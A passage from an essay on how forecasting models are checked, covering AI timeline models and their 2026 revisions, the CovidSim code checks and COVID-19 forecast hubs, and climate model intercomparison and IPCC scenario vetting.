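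Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo then used their own judgement to adjust the model's output. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo added a year, which moved his median to 2030.

### Kwa's two equations

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa published in February 2026, asks when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. The model consists of two equations:

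dS/dt = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [log(C × S) − log E₅₀])

S is software efficiency, C is compute, and C × S is the effective compute of the best AI. L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets L / (1 − f) of labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute.

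Kwa describes the inputs as "basically educated guesses" taken from other timeline models and from asking around:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in S in January 2026 | 5× a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
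| Compute | 2.6× a year until 2029, then slows from 2× in 2030 to 1.25× in 2058 |

A public notebook draws values from these ranges and runs the simulation. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project, and the write-up gives inconsistent values for the median (late 2032 and mid-2032) and for the upper end of the gain in software efficiency (10 million and 100 million).

The description is complete enough for an outsider to roughly recreate the result without the notebook. With every range set to its midpoint, effective compute has to grow about 2 million-fold for f to rise from 37.5% to 99%. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, this takes 5.7 years and ends in autumn 2031. Solving the equations step by step, with compute growth slowing and improvements getting harder, gives a date around the start of 2033.

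If f in the first equation stays at its 2026 value, so that further automation never speeds up research, the same calculation puts 99% automation only about nine months later. The feedback loop therefore contributes little, and the date depends mostly on ordinary growth in compute and software. This fits Kwa's finding that labour's share of returns has little effect on the date.

### Sensitivity and the range from 2028 to 2049

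In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v matter most. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034, and raising 1/v above 3.6 moves it to 2036. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This conclusion is a little too strong, since his range for 1/v extends past 3.6 to 4.2.

He also lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties, but he uses a single value for software growth. In the constant-growth calculation above, lowering software growth from fivefold to threefold a year adds 1.4 years, and raising it to tenfold subtracts 1.2 years. Both rates are within the range of current estimates, so his distribution of dates is probably too narrow.

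Kwa wanted to test the model on years before 2026 but thought a backcast was not feasible, because AI automated so little before 2025. At the midpoints, the model implies that AI could do about 9% of AI research tasks in January 2024, but nobody measured the true share, so there is also nothing to compare a backcast with.

Kwa's main objection to the larger model is to the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. This parameter is set by judgment, and changing it alone moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that time horizon is well enough defined to settle the value. His own model leaves out time horizon and uses estimates of how much AI already helps researchers. Those estimates are also rough, but a plausible error in them moves the date much less.

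### What the agreement is worth

Kwa takes his result as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". They are in one respect, since he removed time horizon, superexponential growth, research taste and any substitution between tasks, and still got a date close to Lifland's.

But his model simplifies the larger one and is not an independent estimate. It keeps the S-shaped automation curve and the equation for diminishing returns, and its compute projection after 2030 approximates the larger model's. He also discussed its assumptions with Lifland. If the shared assumptions are wrong, both dates will be wrong in the same direction. The two dates near 2032 are also for different milestones, since full automation of coding can come well before 99% automation of research.

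### April 2026: faster doubling

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team switched to version 1.1 of METR's data and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both forecasters also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one.

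The update does not list the effect of each change, but Lifland's reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog allows a rough estimate. Starting from Kokotajlo's median parameters, Lifland lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5, which moved the date from June to October 2028. He then raised the required horizon from Kokotajlo's one year to his own 125 years, which moved the date to December 2029. His own median parameters give November 2029, so these two parameters explain almost all of the difference between the two forecasters' model results. He linked to the saved settings for each step.

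By that comparison, changing the doubling time by half a month moves the forecast by about four months. Raising the required horizon 125-fold, or about seven doublings, delayed the forecast by 14 months, which is two months per doubling. At those rates, the shorter doubling time accounts for about a year of Kokotajlo's shift and the lower horizon requirement for about three months.

This separates the parameters but not the reasons for changing them. The team shortened the doubling time partly because new AIs did well, partly because METR had changed its tasks, and partly because the team had analysed the old data further. Only the first reason is clearly new evidence about AI progress.

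### August 2026: research uplift and revenue

In August the team stopped relying on time horizon alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

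months to an automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 for d, which give 21 months, or May 2028.

The evidence on current uplift is poor. An earlier METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who valued AI most were less likely to take part. One survey of Anthropic staff gave 1.25, and another about seven months later gave 4. The first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so the apparent growth may partly reflect different methods.

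With u at 1.04 and Kokotajlo's other values, the formula gives spring 2030. With u at 4, the staff's figure, and the 3.5-month doubling time the team derived from the surveys, it gives May 2027. Uplift is closer to the milestone than time horizon is, but there is no public series of uplift measurements to extrapolate.

The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The team related revenue to Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks and guessed how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by 15 points a year. That implied tenfold annual growth, but the team expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth.

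All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the methods set only one part of the model and share the rest, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project says that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose their values before looking at the results, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before choosing his.

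The team made several other changes at the same time. The program now simulates the training needed to use software improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The team also fixed an assumption that would have made the forecasts too early, namely that AI was not yet speeding up research. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on an evaluation that had not yet been published.

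The forecasts also now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, whereas the model's supplementary notes had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for such slowdowns. Some forecasters had already been assuming no such slowdowns, so the earlier medians may not all be based on the same assumption.

After this, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about two years apart, as they had been in April.

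### November 2026: a result the model had nearly ruled out

The largest revision came less than three months later, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the team calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8.

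Even under Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the August sets, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, whereas Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The team kept the August model and its parameter ranges but used only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May. The selected runs come from the far end of the original distribution, so the result depends heavily on the one estimate used to select them. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, staff surveys and Anthropic's figures on automated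 tasks gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

With its inputs at the midpoints of their ranges, Kwa's model predicts that AI will speed up software research by only about 1.2 times in November 2026. Reaching 1.7 requires nearly every relevant input to be at the aggressive end of its range. If METR's estimate is right, the two models agreed in February partly because both underestimated how much AI would help researchers in 2026.

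Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Although the AI Futures Model's equations are public, its latest revision uses a number based on evidence that only a few people have seen.

Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but soon had doubts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more compute for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. If AI caused 40% of a twofold speedup instead of 80%, its contribution would be 1.3-fold, which would be much closer to the model's prediction.

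His other objection is about the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more of the same research, but people with longer timelines often expect a bottleneck there, such as the need to collect data in other fields. METR's report has no evidence on whether such a bottleneck exists, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

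Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their own model had been wrong. They considered both parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion.

### Separating data, structure and judgement

| Revision | Medians (Kokotajlo, Lifland) | New data | Changed structure | Changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, mid-2030 | METR version 1.1 and three new AIs | None listed | Doubling time, required horizon |
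| August 2026 | November 2027, January 2030 | Uplift surveys, revenue, an unpublished test of research taste | Uplift and revenue methods, training runs, a correction | Weights on each method, research taste |
| November 2026 | 2027 for both, for a superhuman AI researcher | METR's report on Anthropic | Filtered runs, simple extrapolations | How to read METR's estimate |

A reader can usually find out what changed, but not how many months each change moved the forecast. Saved settings help isolate the effect of parameter changes, as Lifland's comparison shows. They help less for August, when the program, the evidence and the definition of the forecast all changed at once, although the team did separately chart the effect of simulating training runs.

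The headline milestone has also changed, from a superhuman coder in April 2025 to an automated coder in December 2025 and a superhuman AI researcher in November 2026. Readers who compare the published dates without checking the definitions will misjudge how far the forecasts have moved.

### Grading the scenario

The team also checks how closely events follow the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and published every result in a spreadsheet. They found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July note raised this figure to roughly 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

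Averaging by category gave an overall figure of 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which they considered less central.

Results varied widely by category. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulated run that matched the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the scenario's website. The shortfall is much larger in Naam's comparison with companies' internal work, where the scenario's 80% time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as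 long as Google's.

The uplift result has changed most. In early 2026, the team's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of the predicted amount, largely because the team had lowered its estimate for the start of 2025. By November, the team interpreted METR's report as putting the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing in nine months probably reflects both real progress and the difficulty of measuring uplift.

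These grades apply to a single storyline, not to the AI Futures Model's probabilities. The closest thing to a test of those probabilities is the November speedup, which had less than a 4% chance under the model. One miss could reflect chance or an error in METR's estimate. A proper score would need many forecasts with stated probabilities and public outcomes.

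## Epidemiology: the CovidSim code check, reporting checklists and forecast hubs

Epidemiologists can compare a forecast with the outcome within weeks, and since 2020 they have scored COVID-19 forecasts in public. Outsiders have also checked an influential epidemiological model, CovidSim, and the case is well documented. CovidSim simulates the spread of a virus through a population. In March 2020 the British government changed its COVID-19 policy partly because of the model's results, at a time when the code was private.

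### A private program behind a public decision

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9, on 16 March 2020. They compared measures such as isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and closing schools. Using a model, they estimated that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing. Imperial College London, where they worked, warned that under the best policy for slowing the spread, about 250,000 people would still die and intensive care units could not cope.

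CovidSim simulates millions of people who live in households and go to schools and workplaces. An infected person has some probability of infecting each person they meet. Each control measure reduces certain kinds of contact.

Neil Ferguson, who led the team, had written the program more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. On 22 March he described it as "thousands of lines of undocumented C" (a programming language), as quoted in *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (Jackson, 2020). Microsoft and the code-hosting company GitHub helped to clean it up. *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a mailing-list post by Rob Alexander (2020), dates the public release to 27 April, six weeks after the report.

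According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the software behind the report had about 15,000 lines of code, and the public release was a cleaned-up version of the original. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) quotes software engineers who called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess".

*Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* reports that members of SPI-M, the government's advisory group on pandemic modelling, rapidly peer reviewed one another's methods and data. But it describes the field's culture of sharing code as "still in its infancy".

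### What the CODECHECK certificate covers

Stephen Eglen, a mathematician at Cambridge, co-founded CODECHECK in 2019 to test the programs behind scientific papers. An author supplies code, data and instructions, and a volunteer "codechecker" runs them. If something fails, the codechecker reports the problem and waits for the author to fix it. The codechecker then publishes a certificate that lists the reproduced figures and tables, describes the steps taken and includes copies of the new output.

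Nüst and Eglen (2021) report in *CODECHECK* that a check usually took two to five hours, not counting the programs' running time, which was sometimes days. They had issued 25 certificates by December 2020, five of them for COVID-19 models.

CODECHECK (2020) published its certificate for Report 9 on 29 May. According to the University of Cambridge, Eglen ran the cleaned-up program and summarised its output with two scripts that Ferguson had provided. His results were identical to those Ferguson got from the same program. They differed slightly from those in the published report, mostly by less than 5%, and showed the same trends.

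Nüst and Eglen distinguish verification, which tests whether code generates the reported output, from validation, which tests whether it uses the right algorithm for the problem. A CODECHECK covers only verification. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, for another Imperial paper, Eglen (2020) warns that the procedure does not test whether the original analysis is correct.

Eglen did not review the epidemiology in Report 9. A bug in the model or in Ferguson's scripts would have affected the original results and Eglen's rerun equally, just as a rerun of the AI 2027 simulation would have reproduced its interpolation bug.

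The certificate did dispel one suspicion about the release, that the clean-up might have changed the results. A separate group of computational scientists later obtained the original private version and reproduced Report 9 exactly. They succeeded only on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and their attempts on a Linux computer failed.

### Rerunning the model

In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) used the public code to investigate a strange result in Report 9's tables. In those tables, closing schools and universities on top of isolating cases, quarantining households and distancing the over-70s increased total deaths.

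They first reproduced the tables in Report 9, averaging ten runs for each scenario. Runs with different random numbers varied by about 5% in total deaths and about five days in peak timing. The remaining differences from the report had known causes, such as a new open population dataset and a different method of assigning people to schools and workplaces.

They then broke down the simulated infections by age. School closures suppressed the first wave, which left many people still susceptible when schools reopened. A second wave spread among the young, and a third reached the elderly when distancing for the over-70s ended. Raising the infection rate at home to an extreme level made little difference, which counts against the rival explanation that children kept at home infect older relatives.

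The result holds only in the model, where no vaccine arrives and the measures last about three months. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert worried that people would take such statements out of context and apply them to the second wave, which was under way at the time.

Rice and colleagues also found a mismatch between the report and its input files that rerunning the program would not reveal. Report 9 describes school and university closures together, but the input file for the scenario above leaves universities open.

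Their last test compared the model with recorded deaths. The most important input here is R₀, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Report 9 used values of up to 2.6, but values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted the deaths best. Because the difference compounds with each round of transmission, one case leads to about 80 new infections in the fifth round if R₀ is 2.4 and about 525 if it is 3.5.

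Rice and colleagues reasonably don't consider the low value a failure of the model, since the better figure was not available in early March. But their good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been, because they chose R₀ after seeing the deaths and set the simulation's starting point to match the early death toll. They acknowledge that changes to other inputs could also have fitted the data.

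### 940 inputs, of which 19 mattered most

The group that reproduced the original version also tested how uncertainty in the inputs affects the predictions. CovidSim has 940 inputs, although many, such as those for vaccination, are not used in its COVID-19 simulations. With advice from Imperial's developers, the group varied 60 inputs and kept the 19 that affected the results most. It then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, varying those 19 across a range of values.

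In both scenarios, social distancing and closures start when weekly intensive care admissions pass one threshold and stop when they fall below another. To measure how much the program widens uncertainty, the group calculated each quantity's standard deviation as a percentage of its mean, then compared the percentage for predicted deaths with the average for the inputs.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
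|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that start and stop closures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average spread of the 19 inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Widening of uncertainty | 3.1-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Share of variation due to three inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

The three inputs were the effect of social distancing on contacts, the delay before cases isolate, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The first two depend on policy and behaviour, so better data on the virus would not have removed most of the uncertainty.

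Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the 3,000 runs was about twice that, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. In the looser scenario, a single run with Report 9's inputs reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, it can take less than 200 days. A minister who saw only the single run could not have told from it how uncertain the date was.

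Even these wide ranges did not cover the recorded deaths well, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The group had kept R₀ fixed within each scenario, so the ranges did not reflect uncertainty in R₀, which Rice and colleagues found to be too low. The group also did not test uncertainty in the model's structure.

None of this refutes Report 9's main conclusion, which was that the government would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. Ferguson's team had not claimed to predict the death toll over the following months.

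### How often outsiders can rerun a disease model

CovidSim received far more attention than most disease models. Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, tested a broader sample of papers released between January 2020 and August 2022. They took 100 papers at random and the 100 most cited, and seven papers were in both groups. They ran any available code on new virtual machines, one with Windows and one with Linux. They set no time limit and corrected small faults such as wrong file paths.

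| Result | 100 random papers | 100 most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Link to data | 67 | 80 |
| Link to code | 19 | 48 |
| All main results reproduced | 4 | 11 |
| Some main results reproduced | 8 | 22 |

Even among papers that shared code, Henderson and colleagues could fully reproduce only about a fifth. The code was often incomplete, because some authors left out the scripts that drew their figures and others relied on private files or supplied only an example of the method. It was very rare for code to run successfully but give different results from the paper. The low rates therefore mostly reflect missing material and are weak evidence of how many models contain errors.

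Of 34 papers in journals that required a statement on code availability, only 18 had a working link to code. Authors can satisfy this requirement by stating that the code is unavailable. Reproduction rates were far higher in the journals that Brodeur and colleagues examined, which enforce their sharing rules.

Henderson and colleagues recommend that authors ask someone else to run their code on a clean computer before publication. They admit that probably very few of their own earlier papers would have passed this test.

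Larger surveys of code and data sharing also found low rates, though they did not run the code. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* used text-mining software on 1,338 papers and found that only 14% shared both code and data. Rates were similar in 2019 and 2021, so the pandemic had not changed sharing habits much.

Modellers who work for governments may share code more often. *Modelling practices, data provisioning, sharing and dissemination needs for pandemic decision-making*, a survey of European teams, reports that 31 of 66 COVID-19 studies had public code. The respondents came from only 11 institutions and described their own work, so the figure may not be typical.

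### The EPIFORGE checklist

A forecast can come with working code and still leave out what a reader needs to judge it, such as whether its author already knew the outcome. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, set out a checklist of 19 items called EPIFORGE 2020. They developed it by consulting modellers and people who use their forecasts. Many of the items would suit any scientific paper, but several deal with problems specific to forecasting:

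- the purpose of the forecast and exactly what it predicts
- whether the authors made it in real time or after the event
- how they measured its accuracy, and how it compares with a benchmark model
- how far ahead it looks, and why
- how uncertain it is, with an explanation for readers without technical training
- a version number with a date, if the authors publish the forecasts as data

The item on timing matters because an author who "forecasts" April's deaths in June can keep adjusting the model until it matches them, even if the program uses no data from after March. The benchmark shows whether a forecast with a seemingly low error rate is more accurate than assuming that next week will resemble this one.

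EPIFORGE also asks authors to publish their code and data or explain why they can't, so a team could follow every item and still keep its code private.

Reviewers can use the checklist to compare papers. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers risk maps for mosquito-borne viruses, turned EPIFORGE into nine criteria worth up to two points each and rated papers "low" if they scored fewer than 10 of the 18 points. These scores measure how well authors describe their work, not how accurate their forecasts are.

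### Weekly forecasts in a fixed format

Nicholas Reich, who co-wrote the checklist, led the COVID-19 Forecast Hub at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The hub began in April 2020 and worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which published the hub's forecasts. Over the next year and a half, more than 90 research groups submitted tens of millions of predictions.

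Each week, the teams uploaded files in the same format, and software rejected any with the wrong layout. For every state and every week ahead, a file gave a set of quantiles for deaths, cases or hospital admissions. A 90% quantile of 1,000 deaths meant the team thought there was a 90% chance of 1,000 deaths or fewer. The public repository recorded when each file arrived, so nobody could change a forecast after the event without leaving a trace.

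The hub tested teams' predictions and did not require them to publish their code, so a team with a secret method could take part on the same terms as everyone else.

The hub then combined the submissions, at first by taking the mean of the teams' values for each quantile and, from the summer of 2020, by taking the median. A single extreme forecast has little effect on the median. For example, if five teams gave 90% quantiles of 900, 950, 1,000, 1,200 and 3,000 deaths, the mean would be 1,410 but the median would be 1,000.

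To score a forecast, the hub's evaluators used a measure that rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses. For a single range, it is:

score = (U − L) + (2 / α) × M

L and U are the ends of the range, α is the probability the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside it, and M is how far the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each death by which the outcome falls outside the range adds ten points to the score.

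Suppose one team gives an 80% range of 800 to 1,200 deaths and another gives 900 to 1,100. Lower scores are better. If 1,000 people die, the first team scores 400 and the second scores 200. If 1,300 die, the scores are 1,400 and 2,200, and the second team does worse because its narrower range missed by more. The full weighted interval score combines the scores for several ranges with the error of the median.

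An evaluation of the hub's death forecasts from April 2020 to October 2021 compared 27 models with a naive baseline, which assumed that the latest weekly count would continue. About two thirds of the models beat the baseline. Individual models' performance varied greatly between states and over time, so a team's success in one wave was a poor predictor of its success in the next. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate.

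Accuracy fell with distance. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

Forecasts of cases were less reliable, especially when the epidemic changed direction. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the forecasters' 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases less than half the time. Combining models reduces error when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but it can't help much when nearly every team misses the same change in direction.

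### Projections for several months

How an epidemic develops over several months depends heavily on events that disease models do not predict, such as new variants and changes in policy. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, therefore asked teams to project what would happen under stated assumptions. A typical round had four scenarios, made by combining two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. Every team ran its own model on all four scenarios and submitted the results in a common format.

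Because the teams used the same assumptions, differences between their results came from the models. In ordinary forecasts, two teams may disagree just because one expects schools to close.

The Scenario Hub combined projections by pooling the teams' probability distributions, which kept their disagreements visible. Suppose one team's model gives a 90% range of 900 to 1,100 deaths and another's gives 2,900 to 3,100. Pooling gives a range of roughly 900 to 3,100. Averaging the ends of the ranges would give 1,900 to 2,100, which neither team considers likely.

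Scenario projections are harder to score than ordinary forecasts, since they can miss because the model was poor or because the assumed conditions never occurred. The hub's evaluators therefore first identified periods when a scenario's assumptions were close to reality. In those periods, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

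The scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made them obsolete. Adding more models to the combination could not have prevented this, because every team started from the same assumptions.

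## Climate science: shared experiments, published review and a retracted damage estimate

Climate scientists began comparing models on shared inputs in 1995, 25 years before the COVID-19 hubs. Many of their projections run to 2050 or 2100, so they do most of their checking long before the outcomes are known. They have checked models of the physical climate most thoroughly. Models of what climate change will cost are more like AI timeline models, because they depend on parameters set by judgment and on curves fitted to patchy data. In 2025 outsiders traced much of one influential cost estimate to faulty figures for a single country.

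### The same experiment for every model

A climate model divides the atmosphere, oceans and land into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research groups around the world run their models on the same inputs and publish the outputs in the same format. To take part in its sixth phase, CMIP6, a group had to run five experiments:

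- a control run that holds conditions at their level in 1850
- a run in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples
- a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and so doubles in 70 years
- a run of the atmosphere alone, using recorded sea temperatures since 1979
- a simulation of the climate from 1850 to 2014

Abruptly quadrupling carbon dioxide in every model is unrealistic, but it isolates the differences between the models, much as shared assumptions did in the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. Modeling groups could then choose from about twenty further sets of experiments, including projections to 2100 under shared emission scenarios.

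Each output file uses standard names and units. Air temperature near the surface, for example, is always "tas", in kelvin. The file also records which model, version and experiment produced it. The groups put their files in a public archive, and a researcher can run a script written to analyse one model on all the others. CMIP requires groups to share their outputs but not their code, and some models are available only under licence.

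The simulation of 1850 to 2014 is a backcast. Modellers knew the temperature record when they adjusted their models, so the simulation is a better test of details such as regional rainfall than of global warming to date.

Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Norway's model is built on an American one, and an Australian model uses the British atmosphere code. Models that share code can share errors. If n models have errors of the same size, with an average correlation of ρ between them, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent models:

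effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If the correlation between models is 0.3 (chosen for illustration), twenty models are equivalent to about three independent ones. Adding more models cannot raise the effective number above about 3.3.

All the models can also be wrong in the same direction. In the CMIP6 models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, judged in 2021 that the true figure was probably between 2.5 and 4 °C. It based this range on other evidence, such as recorded warming and ancient climates, and did not use the models' average as its projection of future warming.

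### Review with the comments attached

IPCC authors send out two drafts for expert review, and governments comment on the second. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer. Review editors check that the authors deal with every comment, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and responses once the report is finished. The Sixth Assessment Report's volume on cutting emissions, published in 2022, drew more than 59,000 comments.

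IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for the annex on scenarios lists each comment with a number, the page and line, the reviewer and the authors' response. One reviewer asked for a paragraph or two on what scenario probabilities such as 50% mean. In the file for the first chapter, a reviewer from the French research agency CNRS pointed out that the chapter had few figures and suggested one on the UN's development goals. The authors replied that they had added some, including one that partly covers the goals. The draft annex, IPCC's *Annex C* (2021), is 301 pages long and marked "Do Not Cite, Quote or Distribute". It is now public, so readers can check what the authors changed.

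This makes it hard for authors to ignore an objection quietly. But reviewers comment on the text, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to rerun a model.

### Which scenarios the IPCC kept

The same report drew on scenarios of future energy use and emissions, most of them from large economic models. During a 22-month open call, modellers submitted 2,266 scenarios with global data, according to Kikstra and colleagues (2022), in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways*. The report's authors then compared each scenario's figures for recent years with the historical record:

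| Quantity | Recorded value | Allowed range | Scenarios outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.51 EJ | ±50% | 377 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.77 EJ | ±30% | 266 |
| Methane emissions, 2019 | 379 Mt | ±20% | 139 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from energy use, 2020 | – | 0–250 Mt | 77 |
| Change in fossil and industrial CO₂, 2010–2020 | – | 0 to +50% | 74 |
| Total primary energy, 2020 | 578 EJ | ±20% | 73 |
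| Fossil and industrial CO₂, 2019 | 37,646 Mt | ±20% | 55 |
| All CO₂, 2019 | 44,251 Mt | ±40% | 23 |

(An exajoule, EJ, is 10¹⁸ joules, and Mt stands for a million tonnes.)

The IPCC counts 1,686 scenarios that passed. Of these, 1,202 (53% of all submissions) had enough data for it to classify them by temperature. The table lists 1,084 failures, but only 580 scenarios failed, so many of them failed more than one test.

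These tests work like a short backcast. A modeller who built a scenario in 2015 had to project solar and wind power for 2020, and one in six scenarios fell outside even the generous range. Passing the tests doesn't show that a scenario is plausible, because it can start from the right emissions in 2019 and still project an impossible outcome for 2050.

The tests also had a technical purpose. Before calculating temperatures, the IPCC's software adjusts each scenario to match recorded emissions and fills in missing gases. Kikstra and colleagues explain that if a scenario starts far from the record, this adjustment can substantially change its later emissions.

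Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, objects that IPCC authors chose the criteria themselves, so the scenarios they assessed do not represent the literature. It counts 2,425 submissions. Kikstra and colleagues confirm that the writing team set the thresholds using expert judgement. Even the full set of submissions did not represent the range of possible futures, because a team that runs one model fifty times contributes fifty scenarios. The share of scenarios that reach some temperature is therefore not a probability.

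*Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), invites modellers to submit scenarios for the next assessment to an open database. The IAMC has published its criteria for vetting them, with a reason for each threshold. In one test, a scenario fails if its emissions differ from the recorded value by more than 20% in 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025. Because the pandemic made 2020 unusual, the IAMC compares that year's figure with both the recorded value and the 2018–2022 average, and uses whichever is more lenient.

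### Taking the FUND model apart

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate it with small integrated assessment models, which link a simple climate model to equations for damage to areas such as farming, health and coasts. GATE takes its general design from this family of models.

In *Climate damages in the FUND model*, Ackerman and Munitz (2012) examined FUND, a model developed by the economists Richard Tol and David Anthoff. As they noted in an earlier working paper, it was one of three models behind the US government's estimate that each ton of carbon dioxide causes $21 in damage. They added switches to the program to turn its features on and off one at a time, which let them split its total damage estimate into 15 kinds of damage.

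FUND projected that climate change would benefit farming overall, mainly because extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. All other damages together were only slightly larger than this benefit, so a modest error in either could greatly change the net damage. If the benefit were 10 and the other damages 12, cutting the benefit by a fifth would double the net damage from 2 to 4. FUND's farming estimates relied on research from 1996 or earlier, so errors of that size were quite possible.

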